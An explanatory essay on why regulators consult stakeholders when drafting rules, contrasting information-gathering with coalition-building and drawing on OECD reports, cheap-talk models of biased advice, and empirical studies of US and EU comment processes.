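# What stakeholder consultation is for when regulators draft rules: gathering information or building support

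## What consultation on draft rules is and what it can be for

Stakeholder consultation means asking people outside government for input on a rule before it is final. Regulators mostly ask those the rule will affect, such as firms, trade unions and consumer or environmental groups, though some consultations are open to anyone. According to the OECD's *Regulating for people* (2025), over 97% of the organisation's 38 member countries, most of them rich, require public consultation on at least some laws and regulations.

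Consultation is any organised request by a drafter for outside input on a rule, a guidance document or a code of practice before the text is final. The drafter is the agency, office or group of appointed experts who write the text. Drafters may consult for different reasons. An environmental agency may need to find out what a filter costs and whether it works in cold weather, or it may already know this but need factory owners not to challenge the rule in court.

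### Rules, guidance and codes of practice

A rule binds the people it covers, whether or not they agree with it. Some rules are primary laws, which a legislature must approve. Others are subordinate regulations, which need only the approval of the head of government, a minister or the cabinet, according to the OECD's *Stakeholder engagement in regulation*. In the United States, federal agencies issue thousands of regulations a year under powers Congress has given them.

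Guidance is a regulator's published reading of the law, or its advice on good practice, and does not legally bind firms. Balla and Dudley (2014), in *Stakeholder Participation and Regulatory Policymaking in the United States*, point out that it often binds them in practice. This is unsurprising, since a firm that departs from its regulator's reading of the law takes a risk.

A code of practice is a text that firms may sign to show how they meet a legal duty. Signing is voluntary, but a firm that does not sign must still meet the duty and show compliance some other way. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is an example.

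The drafter of a code has a stronger reason than the drafter of a rule to care about agreement from the start. A rule can take effect even if every firm it covers objects, but a code fails if no firm signs it, however well the drafter understood the technology. The drafter of a code also tends to have more freedom in how it consults. Deighton-Smith (2002), surveying transparency in OECD countries, observed that governments often developed alternatives to ordinary regulation with little public input, and that the less common alternatives had no clearly defined procedures.

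### When outsiders get a hearing

Regulators can consult before a draft exists, on a published draft, or during the last revision. The OECD calls consultation "early-stage" when officials have identified a problem and are still weighing solutions, and "late-stage" once there is a draft proposal.

The best-known late-stage procedure is notice and comment, which the United States adopted in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The *Administrative Procedure Act*, as reproduced by the National Archives, requires the notice to state the time, place and nature of the proceedings, the legal authority for the rule, and either its terms or a description of the issues. Anyone may then submit written "data, views, or arguments", usually for 30 to 60 days. The agency then publishes the final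 rule with a statement of its basis and purpose and answers to the significant comments, normally at least 30 days before the rule takes effect.

The agency may reject any comment. But according to *Background Document on Public Consultation*, an OECD staff paper by Rodrigo and Andrés Amo, an agency that ignores major comments risks having the rule overturned in court, and it may not rely on factual information that is missing from the public record. The Act also exempts interpretative rules and general statements of policy, which include most guidance, and it lets an agency skip the notice for "good cause". Balla and Dudley estimate that between a third and a half of regulatory actions appear without a prior proposal. Many of these are routine, and among rules with large economic effects the share is under 20%.

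Agencies do much of their thinking before they publish a proposed rule. At the US Environmental Protection Agency, nearly two years often pass between the start of work on a rule and the published proposal. The workplace safety regulator named crystalline silica, a dust that workers inhale, as a top priority in 1998 and proposed a rule in 2013. Agencies can use this period to publish an advance notice with early ideas and questions, or to approach particular firms. Three agencies must hear from small businesses through panels before proposing a rule that would seriously affect many of them. By the time the full draft appears, officials may have committed themselves to one option, a problem Deighton-Smith calls "lock in".

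Regulators revise a draft rule for the last time after comments close and before they publish the final text. In the United States, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews the draft final versions of important rules, and its officials meet with outsiders on request. If an agency still has a specific question after the comment period, it can publish a supplemental notice asking for further comment.

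In OECD figures up to 2021, 29 of 38 countries systematically consulted on draft regulations, but only 7 of 38 did so at an early stage. Facts are most useful before a draft is settled, but the gap doesn't prove that governments have little interest in learning, because a duty to publish a draft is much easier to write into law and to check than a duty to ask good questions early. Early involvement also has more than one purpose, since the OECD recommends it both for the evidence it brings and for the sense of ownership it creates.

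### The main forms

In an open call for comments, the regulator publishes a text or a set of questions and accepts written replies from anyone, though Rodrigo and Andrés Amo report that most countries get few replies except on a handful of controversial proposals. A targeted survey puts specific questions to chosen respondents, which makes sense when only a few organisations know the answer. A workshop brings a limited group together with the officials drafting the rule, so that officials can ask follow-up questions and participants can respond to one another.

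A standing advisory body is a committee of outsiders with a continuing mandate to advise. The United States had about a thousand federal advisory committees in 2014, and the law requires their membership to be balanced. For instance, the council that advises on drinking water rules has equal numbers of members from state and local water agencies, from water suppliers and from the general public. In negotiated drafting, representatives of the affected groups meet with the drafter and try to agree on the text of the rule.

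Deighton-Smith sorts such tools into passive consultation, where the regulator publishes something and receives written comments, and active consultation, where the regulator and stakeholders hold a dialogue. He thinks targeted dialogue is better for narrowing options early and perhaps for producing numbers, while open procedures guard against capture, where a concentrated industry interest gets the rule it wants at everyone else's expense. He advises combining them, with dialogue first and an open call afterwards.

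Each of these forms of consultation can serve more than one purpose. Advisory bodies, for example, are committees with a chair and an agenda, but Rodrigo and Andrés Amo divide them into technical groups, whose experts find information for the regulator, and consensus-seeking bodies, in which interest groups negotiate.

### Information-gathering and coalition-building

Information-gathering means using consultation to learn something that the drafter did not know and that could change the rule's text or the decision to issue it. Drafters mostly look for technical information, meaning facts about costs, feasibility, harms, law or technology that bear on what the rule would do. They can also gather political information about who supports or opposes the rule and what those groups or people are likely to do about it.

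Coalition-building is the use of consultation to create new support for the rule or the drafter. For example, finding out that a trade association is hostile is information-gathering, while holding meetings that end its hostility is coalition-building. Either can succeed without the other, since a drafter may learn a great deal from firms that still oppose the rule, or win firms over without learning anything from them.

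In older OECD work, Rodrigo and Andrés Amo draw a similar distinction between three ways governments deal with the public on regulation. In notification, the government tells people what it has decided. In consultation, it actively seeks the opinions of affected groups, increasingly to gather information for better drafting. In participation, interest groups help set objectives or write the text. Governments usually offer participation to ease implementation and to improve "compliance, consensus, and political support", and they are likely to choose it when they want a stronger sense of ownership than consultation alone would produce.

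The distinction is useful, but it wrongly ties each purpose to one kind of activity. The same paper says ordinary consultation also creates the benefit it assigns to participation, a sense of legitimacy and shared ownership that makes people readier to comply. Groups that help write a text also bring facts. Later OECD draft principles on stakeholder engagement (OECD 2017) describe a scale from providing information to co-production, and ask governments to pursue better evidence, easier compliance, accountability and trust all at once. It is safer to treat purpose and form separately and to ask what the drafter wanted from each consultation.

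### Legal duty and oversight

Drafters also consult because the law requires it. A drafter with only this motive is not seeking information or support, and just needs a record that the consultation took place. Wesselink, Paavola and colleagues treat this as a separate, "legalistic" rationale in *Rationales for public participation in environmental policy and governance*. A German official they interviewed said that "people can have their say and then they are forgotten". The OECD calls this practice "consultation for compliance" and warns that it adds little to the rule and makes both sides cynical.

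Their study also gives some idea of how common each motive is. They sorted the reasons for participation given in 43 interviews with officials, consultants, academics and campaigners in eleven European countries who worked on water or nature protection. An instrumental rationale (smoother implementation, legitimacy and fewer conflicts) came up 40 times, the legalistic one 7 times, a substantive one (outsiders know things that experts miss) 3 times, and a normative one (people have a democratic right to be heard) twice.

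Those numbers understate the importance of information-gathering. The interviewees were carrying out EU directives whose goals were already fixed, so there was less left to learn than if they had been writing rules from scratch. When an interviewee praised extra information as a way of getting things done, the researchers usually counted the remark as instrumental. The sample also leans heavily towards Germany, and the researchers do not claim that it is representative.

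Consultation can also serve oversight, a purpose that belongs to someone other than the drafter. An overseer is a body that can approve, block or punish the drafter, such as a legislature, a ministry or, for some EU texts, the European Commission. Published drafts and comments help an overseer see what the drafter is doing and who objects. US courts rely heavily on this record, including the agency's treatment of comments, when they review a rule. Consultation can serve oversight whether or not the drafter finds the scrutiny useful. It becomes coalition-building only when the drafter uses the record to win the overseer's backing.

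### One meeting, either purpose

Suppose a regulator has to decide how soon after a serious safety incident a company must report it. An official invites five companies to a workshop and asks how long they need to confirm that something has gone wrong, who has to sign the report, and what they can say about causes in the first few days. She learns that they can confirm an incident within a day but need about two weeks to explain it. She had planned a single deadline, but now writes one for reporting the incident and a later one for explaining it. The workshop gave her the information she wanted, though the companies may still dislike the rule.

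Now suppose that she and her ministry have already settled on 72 hours. She invites the same companies and asks the same questions, because she expects people to resist the deadline less if they have had a chance to explain their difficulties. She gives way on the layout of the form. When she sends the draft to the minister, she can add that the industry's main companies accept the deadline.

The minutes of the two workshops might be nearly identical, but the workshops differ in whether the number could still have changed and whom the official would have invited if she had needed to choose. For the first, she should want a small company with excellent incident logs, even if it has no influence, while a large trade association would be more useful at the second, even if it knows little about incident reporting.

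Real procedures have the same ambiguity. Under the US Paperwork Reduction Act, as Balla and Dudley describe it, an agency that wants to collect information must give 60 days' notice and ask whether the collection is necessary and whether its estimate of the burden is accurate. The agency is asking for facts about hours and costs, but a company that replies with a very high estimate may be supplying a fact, expressing opposition, or both.

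Motives are hard to observe, and drafters usually have several at once. It is more useful to ask what a drafter would do differently if it had only one purpose, since the distinction between purposes has practical value only if it affects what drafters do. Wesselink and colleagues predict that a drafter with a purely substantive rationale would include people who have additional knowledge, take in all knowledge and views, and be willing to change the policy's goals in light of the evidence. A drafter with a purely instrumental rationale would include people who can block the policy or are needed to carry it out, take in only selected knowledge and views, and keep the goals fixed.

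According to Rodrigo and Andrés Amo, the Netherlands tried to keep "advice", which supplied expertise, institutionally separate from "consultation", which supplied consent. The chief consultative body, the Social and Economic Council, had 15 members for employers, 15 for employees and 15 independent experts. Advisory bodies were meant to choose members for expertise alone, but people with direct interests ended up on them too. Critics also complained that the system fixed consensus solutions before parliament had its say. The government cut the number of advisory boards from 491 in 1976 to 108 in 1993, then abolished the rest in 1997 and gave each ministry a single advisory body, partly to separate advice from consultation again. Ministries later thought the reform had improved matters, but worried that too many consultative groups had come back.

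## How consultation gives drafters technical information

### What drafters lack and who has it

Besides costs and feasibility, a regulator needs to know whether the market would correct a harm on its own and how firms are likely to respond to each remedy. Staff can find some of this technical information in published research, but much of the rest is in company records.

Firms collect technical information in the course of business. A chemical manufacturer knows its labour costs, and it will know that a filter fails in cold weather long before anyone publishes a paper about it. The manufacturer has less reason to study what its waste does to a river, and may keep quiet if it finds out, so drafters have to ask others about such effects. Environmental groups study pollution, doctors see the side effects of medicines, and a renewable energy company has good reason to document damage that an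 oil company would prefer not to discuss.

Regulators depend more on the firms they regulate in fields with few other sources of information. Banks hold nearly all the information about their own assets, so banking regulators rely heavily on them. Food regulators rely less on manufacturers, because regulators, consumer organisations and university laboratories can test ingredients for health risks themselves.

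Outsiders volunteer what they know because it affects the rule. A firm that expects an ill-informed rule to cost it ten million euros will pay an engineer to write to the regulator. But that potential loss also gives the firm a reason to skew the engineer's numbers.

### Advice that nobody can check

The standard model of this problem is the Crawford-Sobel model, from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). A sender who knows something that a receiver does not sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Economists call this cheap talk because sending the message does not in itself make the sender worse off and the receiver cannot verify it.

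Suppose the sender is a firm and the receiver is a regulator deciding how lenient to make a rule. The true cost of complying, θ, is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The firm knows θ, while the regulator knows only the range. The regulator chooses leniency a and wants it to match the true cost, so its loss is (a − θ)². The firm wants leniency to exceed the true cost by b, so its loss is (a − θ − b)². Because the losses are squared, doubling an error quadruples the loss.

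An exact report cannot work here. If the regulator believed whatever number it received, a firm with a true cost of 0.30 and b = 0.05 would report 0.35. The regulator would expect this and subtract 0.05, so the firm would report 0.40, and so on.

A rough report can be credible because exaggerating would get the firm more leniency than it wants. When b is 0.05, the firm can credibly tell the regulator that its cost is low (below about 0.13), medium (0.13 to 0.47) or high (above 0.47). The regulator's best response is to set leniency at the middle of the reported range, which is about 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. A firm with a true cost of 0.10, for example, would like leniency of 0.15. Reporting a low cost gets it 0.08 less than that, while claiming a medium cost would get it 0.15 more, so it does better by telling the truth.

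A firm exactly on the border between two grades must be indifferent between them, or firms just to one side of it would switch. This condition determines the cut-offs. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), a set of MIT course notes, shows that each cut-off equals twice the one before it, minus the one before that, plus 4b, so each grade is 4b wider than the grade below. If there are N grades and the lowest has width w, the widths add up to Nw + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since w must be positive, N grades are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. *Cheap Talk* (Dean, 2017) derives an equivalent limit for a version in which the bias runs the other way.

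When b = 0.05, the firm can use three grades, because 12 × 0.05 = 0.6 is below 1, but not four, because 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 is above 1. The lowest grade has a width of (1 − 0.6)/3, or about 0.13, the middle one about 0.33 and the highest about 0.53. Even two grades require 4b to be below 1, so once b reaches 0.25 the firm can tell the regulator nothing useful.

The table applies the same formulas to other values of b. The last column compares the regulator's average loss with what it would be if the regulator heard nothing and chose 0.5.

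| Firm's bias (b) | Most grades possible | Cut-offs | Cut in the regulator's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0% |

A modestly biased firm is still well worth consulting. But the regulator gains little by demanding a precise figure, because it can trust only the broad grade of cost the firm reports. The grades cover the narrowest ranges where costs are low, so the regulator learns more about the cost from a firm that admits a requirement is cheap than from one that calls it expensive.

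The firm also loses from its own bias. Its average loss equals the regulator's plus b², so both sides prefer the more informative outcome, as Wolitzky points out. If the firm could commit to honesty before learning its costs, it would want to do so.

The model also has an outcome that theorists call babbling, which is possible at every value of b. If the regulator ignores every message, the firm has no reason to make its messages informative, and if the messages contain no information, the regulator is right to ignore them. This can easily happen in a consultation that officials hold only because the law requires it.

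Real regulators also don't know b, the gap between a firm's interests and their own. They have to guess it, and if they guess wrong, they discount the firm's claims too much or too little.

Full honesty becomes possible if the true answer can take only a few values that lie far apart. In one of Wolitzky's examples, the possible values are 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and b is 3/16. A firm whose true value is 0 would gain by claiming 1/4, because this brings it within 1/16 of what it wants instead of 3/16. If b were below 1/8, half the gap between neighbouring values, the same lie would leave the firm further from what it wants than the truth would. So a regulator may get a more honest answer by asking whether a technology needs a new building than by asking how much it costs.

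Comparisons can be credible even when the sender wants the same outcome whatever the facts are. Wolitzky presents an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and a buyer will take at most one. The seller knows what each good is worth to the buyer and cares only about making a sale. The buyer can believe the seller about which good is better, because the seller gains nothing by naming the wrong one. This advice raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a regulator could ask a firm which of two requirements is harder to meet. The firm has less reason to distort the ranking than to exaggerate the difficulty of both, unless it dislikes one requirement for another reason, such as the lawsuits that requirement might invite.

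### Evidence, opponents and penalties

In cheap talk the sender can say anything. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, by Kartik, contrasts this with an approach that Grossman and Milgrom began in 1981, in which the sender can withhold information but cannot lie about it. For example, a firm might hold invoices, meter readings or test results that prove its costs, and can choose only whether to show them.

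If every firm can prove its compliance cost and wants as much leniency as it can get, the regulator can learn every firm's cost, even from firms that don't want to help. Suppose costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the regulator assumes that a silent firm has the average cost of 0.5, all the firms with costs above 0.5 will produce their invoices. The firms that remain silent now have an average cost of 0.25, so those above 0.25 will produce theirs. This continues until the regulator can infer that a silent firm has no compliance cost.

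The argument depends on the regulator knowing that the firm has the evidence. If some firms have never measured their costs, a silent firm may lack the figures rather than be withholding them, and the regulator cannot safely assume the worst. Firms also cannot prove everything a drafter wants to know, such as what a device will cost once it is built. Nobody has to reply to an open call for comments, so most silence there means nothing. A regulator with legal power to demand documents has less need to interpret silence.

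Still, the argument gives drafters a good reason to ask for records rather than opinions. An official who wants to know how quickly companies can explain a safety incident could ask each company for the dated logs of its last ten incidents. She should specify the last ten because a company allowed to choose could send its ten most awkward cases.

In theory, regulators can also learn the truth by consulting people who want opposite things. Suppose two people both know the truth, and the regulator will respond to any disagreement between them with an action they both hate. Neither can then gain by lying if the other is honest. Wolitzky concedes that these assumptions are not necessarily realistic. A real agency could hardly promise to write a terrible rule whenever two experts disagree, and honest experts often disagree because their measurements differ.

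Lu (2017) addresses this last difficulty by studying several senders and keeping only the results that survive when the senders may observe the truth with some error. The receiver then learns only that the truth lies within some interval, as with a single sender, but still benefits from consulting senders whose biases are small and opposite. This suggests that a drafter would learn more from a fairly moderate industry engineer and a fairly moderate environmental scientist than from the fiercest advocate on each side.

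Opponents are also useful because they look for mistakes in each other's evidence. American courts made this easier in the 1970s, when they began to require agencies to answer major comments and disclose their data. *Enhancing the Role of Public Interest Organizations in Rulemaking via Pre-Notice Transparency* (Murphy, 2012) traces these duties to a 1973 case about cement plants and a 1977 case about smoked fish, in which the judges reasoned that people cannot criticise data they have not seen. A later court said agencies need to answer only comments that, if true, would require a change in the proposed rule. This is also a good working test of whether a comment contains technical information that a drafter can use.

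However, the courts also require the final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, so that nobody is surprised by a rule they had no chance to discuss. An agency that learns something very unexpected from the comments may therefore have to publish a new proposal and start again, which makes small findings easier to act on at this stage than large ones.

Penalties for false statements fall between cheap talk and hard evidence, because the firm can lie but is penalized for it. Suppose the penalty is k times the square of the exaggeration, and that possible costs have no upper or lower limit. The firm then does best to overstate its cost by b/k. With b at 0.05 and k at 1, it adds 0.05 to the true figure, and doubling k halves the exaggeration. A regulator who knows both b and k can subtract the exaggeration to find the true cost. If the scale has an upper limit, firms with the highest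 costs can't exaggerate by the full amount, and their statements become harder to tell apart.

Giving a false figure can hurt a firm even if the regulator does not fine it. A firm that deals with the same regulator every year may lose credibility in the next consultation. A firm that expects to deal with the regulator only once has less to lose. Forecasts are hard to punish in either case, because a firm that predicted high costs can always say afterwards that it found a cheaper method.

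### Who supplies the information

All of these methods depend on the right people taking part. The best figures on who takes part are for the European Union's regulatory agencies, which advise the European Commission on new rules and draft the detailed provisions that put existing ones into effect. Ten of the sixteen agencies operating at the start of 2015 held public consultations. Researchers identified 413 consultations from 2013 and 2014 and had enough documents to analyse 358 of them, which drew 2,677 different participants. They sorted the participants into regulated industries, other businesses, non-business groups (such as consumer organisations, environmental groups and trade unions), experts and public authorities.

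The regulated industry made up 86% of participants in consultations on banking and on energy, 77% in telecoms, 69% in securities, 61% in insurance and pensions, and about half in medicines and in aviation safety. Non-business groups made up about 5% of participants overall. They were absent from 70% of the consultations, while the regulated industry was absent from 7%.

These proportions probably overstate the imbalance in some fields. The energy figure, for example, counts wind and oil companies together as regulated firms, though they have good reasons to contradict each other. The proportions also do not measure how much information each participant provides. One consumer group with a decisive laboratory test may teach the regulator more than forty banks that signed the same letter.

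The imbalance is still serious. A drafter who hears only from firms that want more leniency can't compare their claims with those of an opposing group, and if the firms coordinate through a trade association, fifty replies may contain little more information than one. Non-business groups are also the most likely to have studied harms to people outside the industry. In finance, there may be hardly any such groups. In 2010, members of the European Parliament worried that financial firms faced no organised counterweight and called for a new organisation, which became Finance Watch, to develop its own expertise.

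Drafters have limited influence over who takes part. After adjusting for other factors, the researchers estimated that non-business groups made up 9% of participants in consultations on future policy and long-term strategy, against 3% when the agency was filling in the details of existing law. For experts, the shares were 23% and 12%. The estimated non-business share was 7% when the announcement was in plain language and 2% when it was highly complex. These estimates have wide margins of error, and the plainer announcements may simply have covered easier subjects. Longer consultation periods made no detectable difference, and neither did the choice between set questions and an open invitation to comment.

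Non-business groups held 12% of the places on the agencies' standing advisory committees, more than double their share in public consultations. This would make sense if these groups stay out of consultations because following dozens of technical drafts is too demanding, since an agency can give committee members papers, briefings and a permanent seat.

*Bandwagons and Quiet Corners in Regulatory Governance*, by Braun, Albareda and colleagues, provides similar evidence from an earlier stage of EU rule-making. It examined 47 regulations that the EU passed in 2015 and 2016. The European Commission had consulted 2,656 organisations on them, with between 1 and 341 taking part per regulation. Participants were more numerous and more varied when a regulation attracted more political attention and when the Commission used more kinds of consultation, such as workshops and expert groups alongside an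 online call. Drafters have little control over political attention, but they can add a workshop. However, the Commission may have used more methods on rules that it already expected to interest many groups, so adding a workshop may have less effect than the correlation suggests.

In the United States, *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) followed ninety Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rulemakings on toxic air pollution, from before each rule was proposed until after it was final. It too found a great deal of participation and stark imbalances between interest groups.

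### Too much information

Drafters can also receive more material than they can use. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, argues that Congress and the courts have failed to make anyone filter the information that enters US rulemaking, and that participants have an incentive to send too much.

The duty to answer comments creates much of this incentive, since every point a firm raises takes up staff time and gives the firm another possible ground for a lawsuit. A long submission can therefore benefit the firm even if nobody learns anything from it. Murphy quotes Wagner's observation that the EPA typically writes a report of more than a hundred pages in response to comments, even for minor rules. Wagner calls it "information capture" when regulated industries gain influence over a rule by overwhelming the agency with technical material, whether or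 not the material is persuasive.

This weakens the remedies for biased advice. The argument that firms will disclose everything holds only if the regulator can read everything they disclose. A firm told to hand over test results can send ten thousand pages, with the embarrassing result on page 6,000. The regulator would normally count on the firm's opponents to find it, but a small environmental group cannot pay someone to read ten thousand pages either. Technical language also makes it harder for anyone but specialists to take part. Mass comment campaigns add to the volume, though identical letters are quick to sort.

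Wagner's argument is about American law, where the threat of a lawsuit is unusually strong. A drafter who doesn't have to answer each point in writing can skim, and has less to fear from a long submission. That drafter can also more easily miss or ignore the one page that matters.

Specific questions should help in either system. In the Crawford-Sobel model, a moderately biased firm can credibly tell the regulator only which of three grades applies, so a long essay on the same subject adds nothing. The EU agencies' experience also suggests that a questionnaire would not drive away the groups that already seldom respond. However, a questionnaire covers only what the drafter knew to ask, so it should leave some space for other information.

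### Whether comments change the final rule

American scholars have argued for decades about whether comments affect rules. *Deliberative Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2021) describes one camp that regards notice and comment as largely window-dressing for an outcome the agency has already chosen. Another camp thinks comments inform rules, even if participation is not fully inclusive. Murphy is close to the first camp, writing that the comment process is, "to a rounding error", a way of building a record for the courts.

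Yackee and Yackee (2006) tested whether the process favours business by analysing over 30 US rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that business commenters had important influence over the content of the final rules and other commenters did not, and that business influence grew as business made up a larger share of the commenters. So at least some commenters apparently do affect the rules. The sample is small and now old, and the result contradicted earlier studies.

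Their finding has two possible explanations. Businesses may have changed the rules by giving agencies information they lacked, or agencies may have given way because businesses could sue them or complain to Congress. The effect of the number of businesses seems to favour the second explanation, since the twentieth company to report the same fact adds little to what the agency knows. But if twenty companies measured their costs separately and got similar answers, their results are much better evidence than one company's word.

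Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, looked at a later point in the process and used a different measure, whether a regulation's text changed during White House review. Across more than 1,500 reviewed regulations, they found that lobbying was associated with change. Change was more likely when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. Interest groups choose which rules to lobby on, so they used a statistical model that allows for this selection.

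The agency has usually finished its technical work by the time of the White House review, so there should be fewer facts left to discover. Political pressure is therefore a more likely explanation here than it is for written comments. Another possible explanation is that companies bring the reviewers better figures, since the reviewers check the agency's estimates of costs and benefits.

Maraam Dwidar, who discussed her research in the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, used computers to analyse the text of many rules and comments. She found that agencies do change rules in response to comments from interest groups, especially when the comments come from coalitions of different kinds of organisation. Agencies looking for reliable information would be expected to respond this way, because a claim endorsed by groups with different interests is less likely to reflect the bias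 of any one of them. Agencies looking for broad support would be expected to do the same.

Costa and Desmarais's *Public Comments' Influence on Science Use in U.S. Rulemaking* examines whether comments affect the science that the EPA uses in its emission standards. They note that earlier studies disagree about which kinds of participation matter and under what conditions. A major reason influence is hard to trace is that many outsiders often ask for the same change. If a company, its trade association and a senator all want a longer deadline and the agency grants it, the text of the final rule will not show which of them was responsible, or whether the agency had decided on its own that the deadline was too short.

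Counting changes between drafts can mislead in other ways. A comment that confirms the agency's cost estimate with real data is valuable but doesn't change the text. An agency can also propose a stricter rule than it wants and then retreat to the one it had planned, so that it appears to respond to comments without having learned anything from them. Comparing drafts is still worthwhile, because an agency that never changes a rule probably learned little from the comments.

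The agency's written answers to comments are a better place to look for evidence that it learned something, because the agency has to explain its decisions there. Suppose it proposed one filter and then wrote that operating data from three plants showed the filter clogging in winter. A reader can check the data and see whether the final rule requires a different filter. Because courts may review these answers, agencies will prefer to cite plant data even when the real reason for a change was pressure from Congress, but they can cite the data only if somebody sent it to them.

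## How consultation shows drafters who supports and who opposes a rule

An agency can get every cost and deadline right and still lose the rule because an industry sues or a legislature intervenes. So drafters also want political information about the rule's supporters and opponents.

Learning political information, such as whether the water companies will go to court, is part of both gathering information and building support. Drafters learn it as they learn other facts, and they can be wrong about it. It has no bearing on whether a filter works, but officials use it to judge whether the rule will survive and where a concession would help most.

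### Finding support and creating it

In 2015 Gina McCarthy, then head of the EPA, told the Senate that 87.1% of the more than one million comments on the agency's Waters of the United States proposal were supportive. The proposal defined which waters federal law protects. *Lost in the Flood*, by Balla, Beck and colleagues, reports that about 90% of the comments came from mass comment campaigns, in which an organisation writes a letter and its members and supporters submit identical or nearly identical copies.

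A count of unsolicited comments would have given the EPA rough political information. But the New York Times, as quoted in Reason's *Environmental Protection Agency*, reported that the agency, together with environmental groups, had "orchestrated a drive to counter political opposition from Republicans." An official who recruits supporters and then counts them mostly learns how well the recruiting went. The count may still be useful to show the Senate, but as a way to build a coalition rather than to gather information.

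Critics said the drive broke a law against lobbying by agencies. *Social Media in Rulemaking* (2022), a law review article on the same rule, argues that the spending laws put very few practical limits on how agencies use social media in rulemaking, though some reasons for using it are easier to defend legally than others.

A campaign partly creates the opinion it reports, even when the agency plays no part in it. Most people have no view on a draft rule until an organisation they trust emails them about it. The number of responses therefore shows how many people an organisation could persuade to act rather than how many already agreed, and this may be more useful to an official trying to predict trouble.

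### Two routes from comments to the final rule

*Policy Influence*, by the political scientist Devin Judge-Lord, describes two ways a pressure campaign could change a rule. The comments could work directly, by persuading the officials. Officials can infer from a large response that many people care, that the organisation behind it is willing to spend money on the fight, and that the conflict could spread. The comments could also work indirectly, by persuading members of Congress to press the agency.

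Judge-Lord's best example of the indirect path is the "Do Not Call" rule, which let Americans opt out of telemarketing calls. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission expected the industry's allies in Congress to block it. After consumer groups encouraged people to comment, thousands wrote in support. Officials told Judge-Lord that the volume "scared off" the legislators the industry was counting on, and the next year Congress wrote the agency's authority into law. By contrast, members of Congress forced the agency to back down on rules for funerals and used cars after learning how many undertakers and car dealers lived in their districts.

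Political scientists often compare interest groups to a fire alarm that alerts legislators when an agency misbehaves. Judge-Lord adds that a group's campaign can also attract legislators who want credit for a popular rule, or discourage the rule's opponents from getting involved.

He puts the two paths into a formal model by adapting one from Brian Libgober. An official chooses a policy by weighing her own preference against the preferences of every group that might comment. The weight αᵢ measures how much she cares about satisfying group i. In Libgober's version the weights are fixed and known, so groups comment only when they expect to win and every rule that attracts comments should change. Real rules often attract comments and stay the same. Judge-Lord therefore splits the weight into three parts:

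αᵢ = tᵢ + sᵢ + dᵢ

Here tᵢ is the official's fixed attitude to the group, dᵢ is the change when comments persuade her directly, and sᵢ is the change when her political surroundings shift, for instance because a senator writes in support of the group. A group cannot be sure of dᵢ or sᵢ in advance, so it may campaign hard and still fail.

### What pressure campaigns achieve

Judge-Lord collected about 58 million comments on proposed rules from 161 US agencies between 2005 and 2020. He used software to delete any ten-word phrase that came from the proposal, then to find comments that shared a ten-word phrase with at least 99 other comments. He treated these as form letters and traced them to the organisations that supplied the text. He also grouped organisations into coalitions when they lobbied together on a rule.

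Research assistants then read a smaller sample by hand. It contained 31 rules with a mass comment campaign and 45 rules on which the same organisations had commented without one. They noted what each organisation had asked for, compared the draft with the final rule, and scored the organisation's success from 2, when the agency did most of what it wanted, to −2, when the rule moved decidedly the other way. The sample had 256 coalitions, 102 of them single organisations.

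Two of his cases show how the scoring works. A coalition of fifteen environmental organisations mobilised 943,931 comments on the Waters of the United States rule. The EPA kept the protections they wanted for tributaries and added some for other waters, but did not change the exemptions for ditches, so the coalition scored 1. On an earlier rule about fine particles in the air, a coalition of three environmental groups ran no campaign. The EPA dropped the policy they objected to but let states delay, so this coalition also scored 1.

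The wider results also give little sign that campaigns help. Among coalitions representing private interests, mostly businesses, those with a campaign scored 0.45 points higher than those without, after adjustment for the coalition's size, its position on the rule, the agency and the president. That difference is well within the margin of error, and only 11 private coalitions in the sample ran a campaign. Among public interest coalitions, such as environmental or consumer groups, those with a campaign scored about one point lower.

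Letters from the public are unlikely to make agencies more hostile. Public interest groups need members, donors and contact lists, so they have reasons to campaign even when they expect to lose, while companies have little reason to pay for a hopeless campaign. Judge-Lord also compared each organisation's results across different rules and again found lower success when public interest coalitions campaigned. This makes it harder to argue that the organisations that campaign are simply weaker lobbyists. The losses were concentrated under President Trump, when left-leaning groups were fighting rules they had little chance of stopping.

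The study could also miss some influence. An agency that expects many angry letters may soften its draft before publication, and comparing the draft with the final rule would then show no change. The scoring also gives priority to changes in the text over delays, which are easier to win.

A coalition's position on the proposed rule and the number of organisations in it predicted success much better. Supporters scored about 1.5 points higher than opponents, partly because agencies often publish the final rule unchanged. Coalitions with more organisations also did better. Unlike Yackee and Yackee, Judge-Lord found no advantage for business, though the rules he studied were far more contentious than theirs.

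The evidence on the indirect path, through Congress, is more confusing. Judge-Lord concludes that members of Congress are more likely to get involved when groups mobilise the public, that coalitions succeed more often when more legislators support them, and that legislators disproportionately side with business-led coalitions. If all of this is right, public campaigns do work through Congress, but mostly for business-led coalitions, which seldom run them.

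His tables support only part of this. Rules with more mass comments attracted more comments from Congress, although a controversial rule would attract both anyway. Private coalitions with a campaign had about twice as many supportive legislators as those without one, and public interest coalitions with a campaign had about a fifth more. (Judge-Lord calls the main campaign estimate statistically insignificant in his text but marks it as significant in his table.) But each extra legislator was associated with only 0.008 points more success on a scale from −2 to 2, which is indistinguishable from zero. At that rate, even 18 legislators, the most any coalition had, would add less than 0.15 points.

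The claim about business is also hard to reconcile with his estimates. After he adjusts for other factors, public interest coalitions without a campaign had about twice as many supportive legislators as similar private ones. Legislators may still favour business in total, since the adjusted comparison does not measure total support, but the chapter does not establish whether they do.

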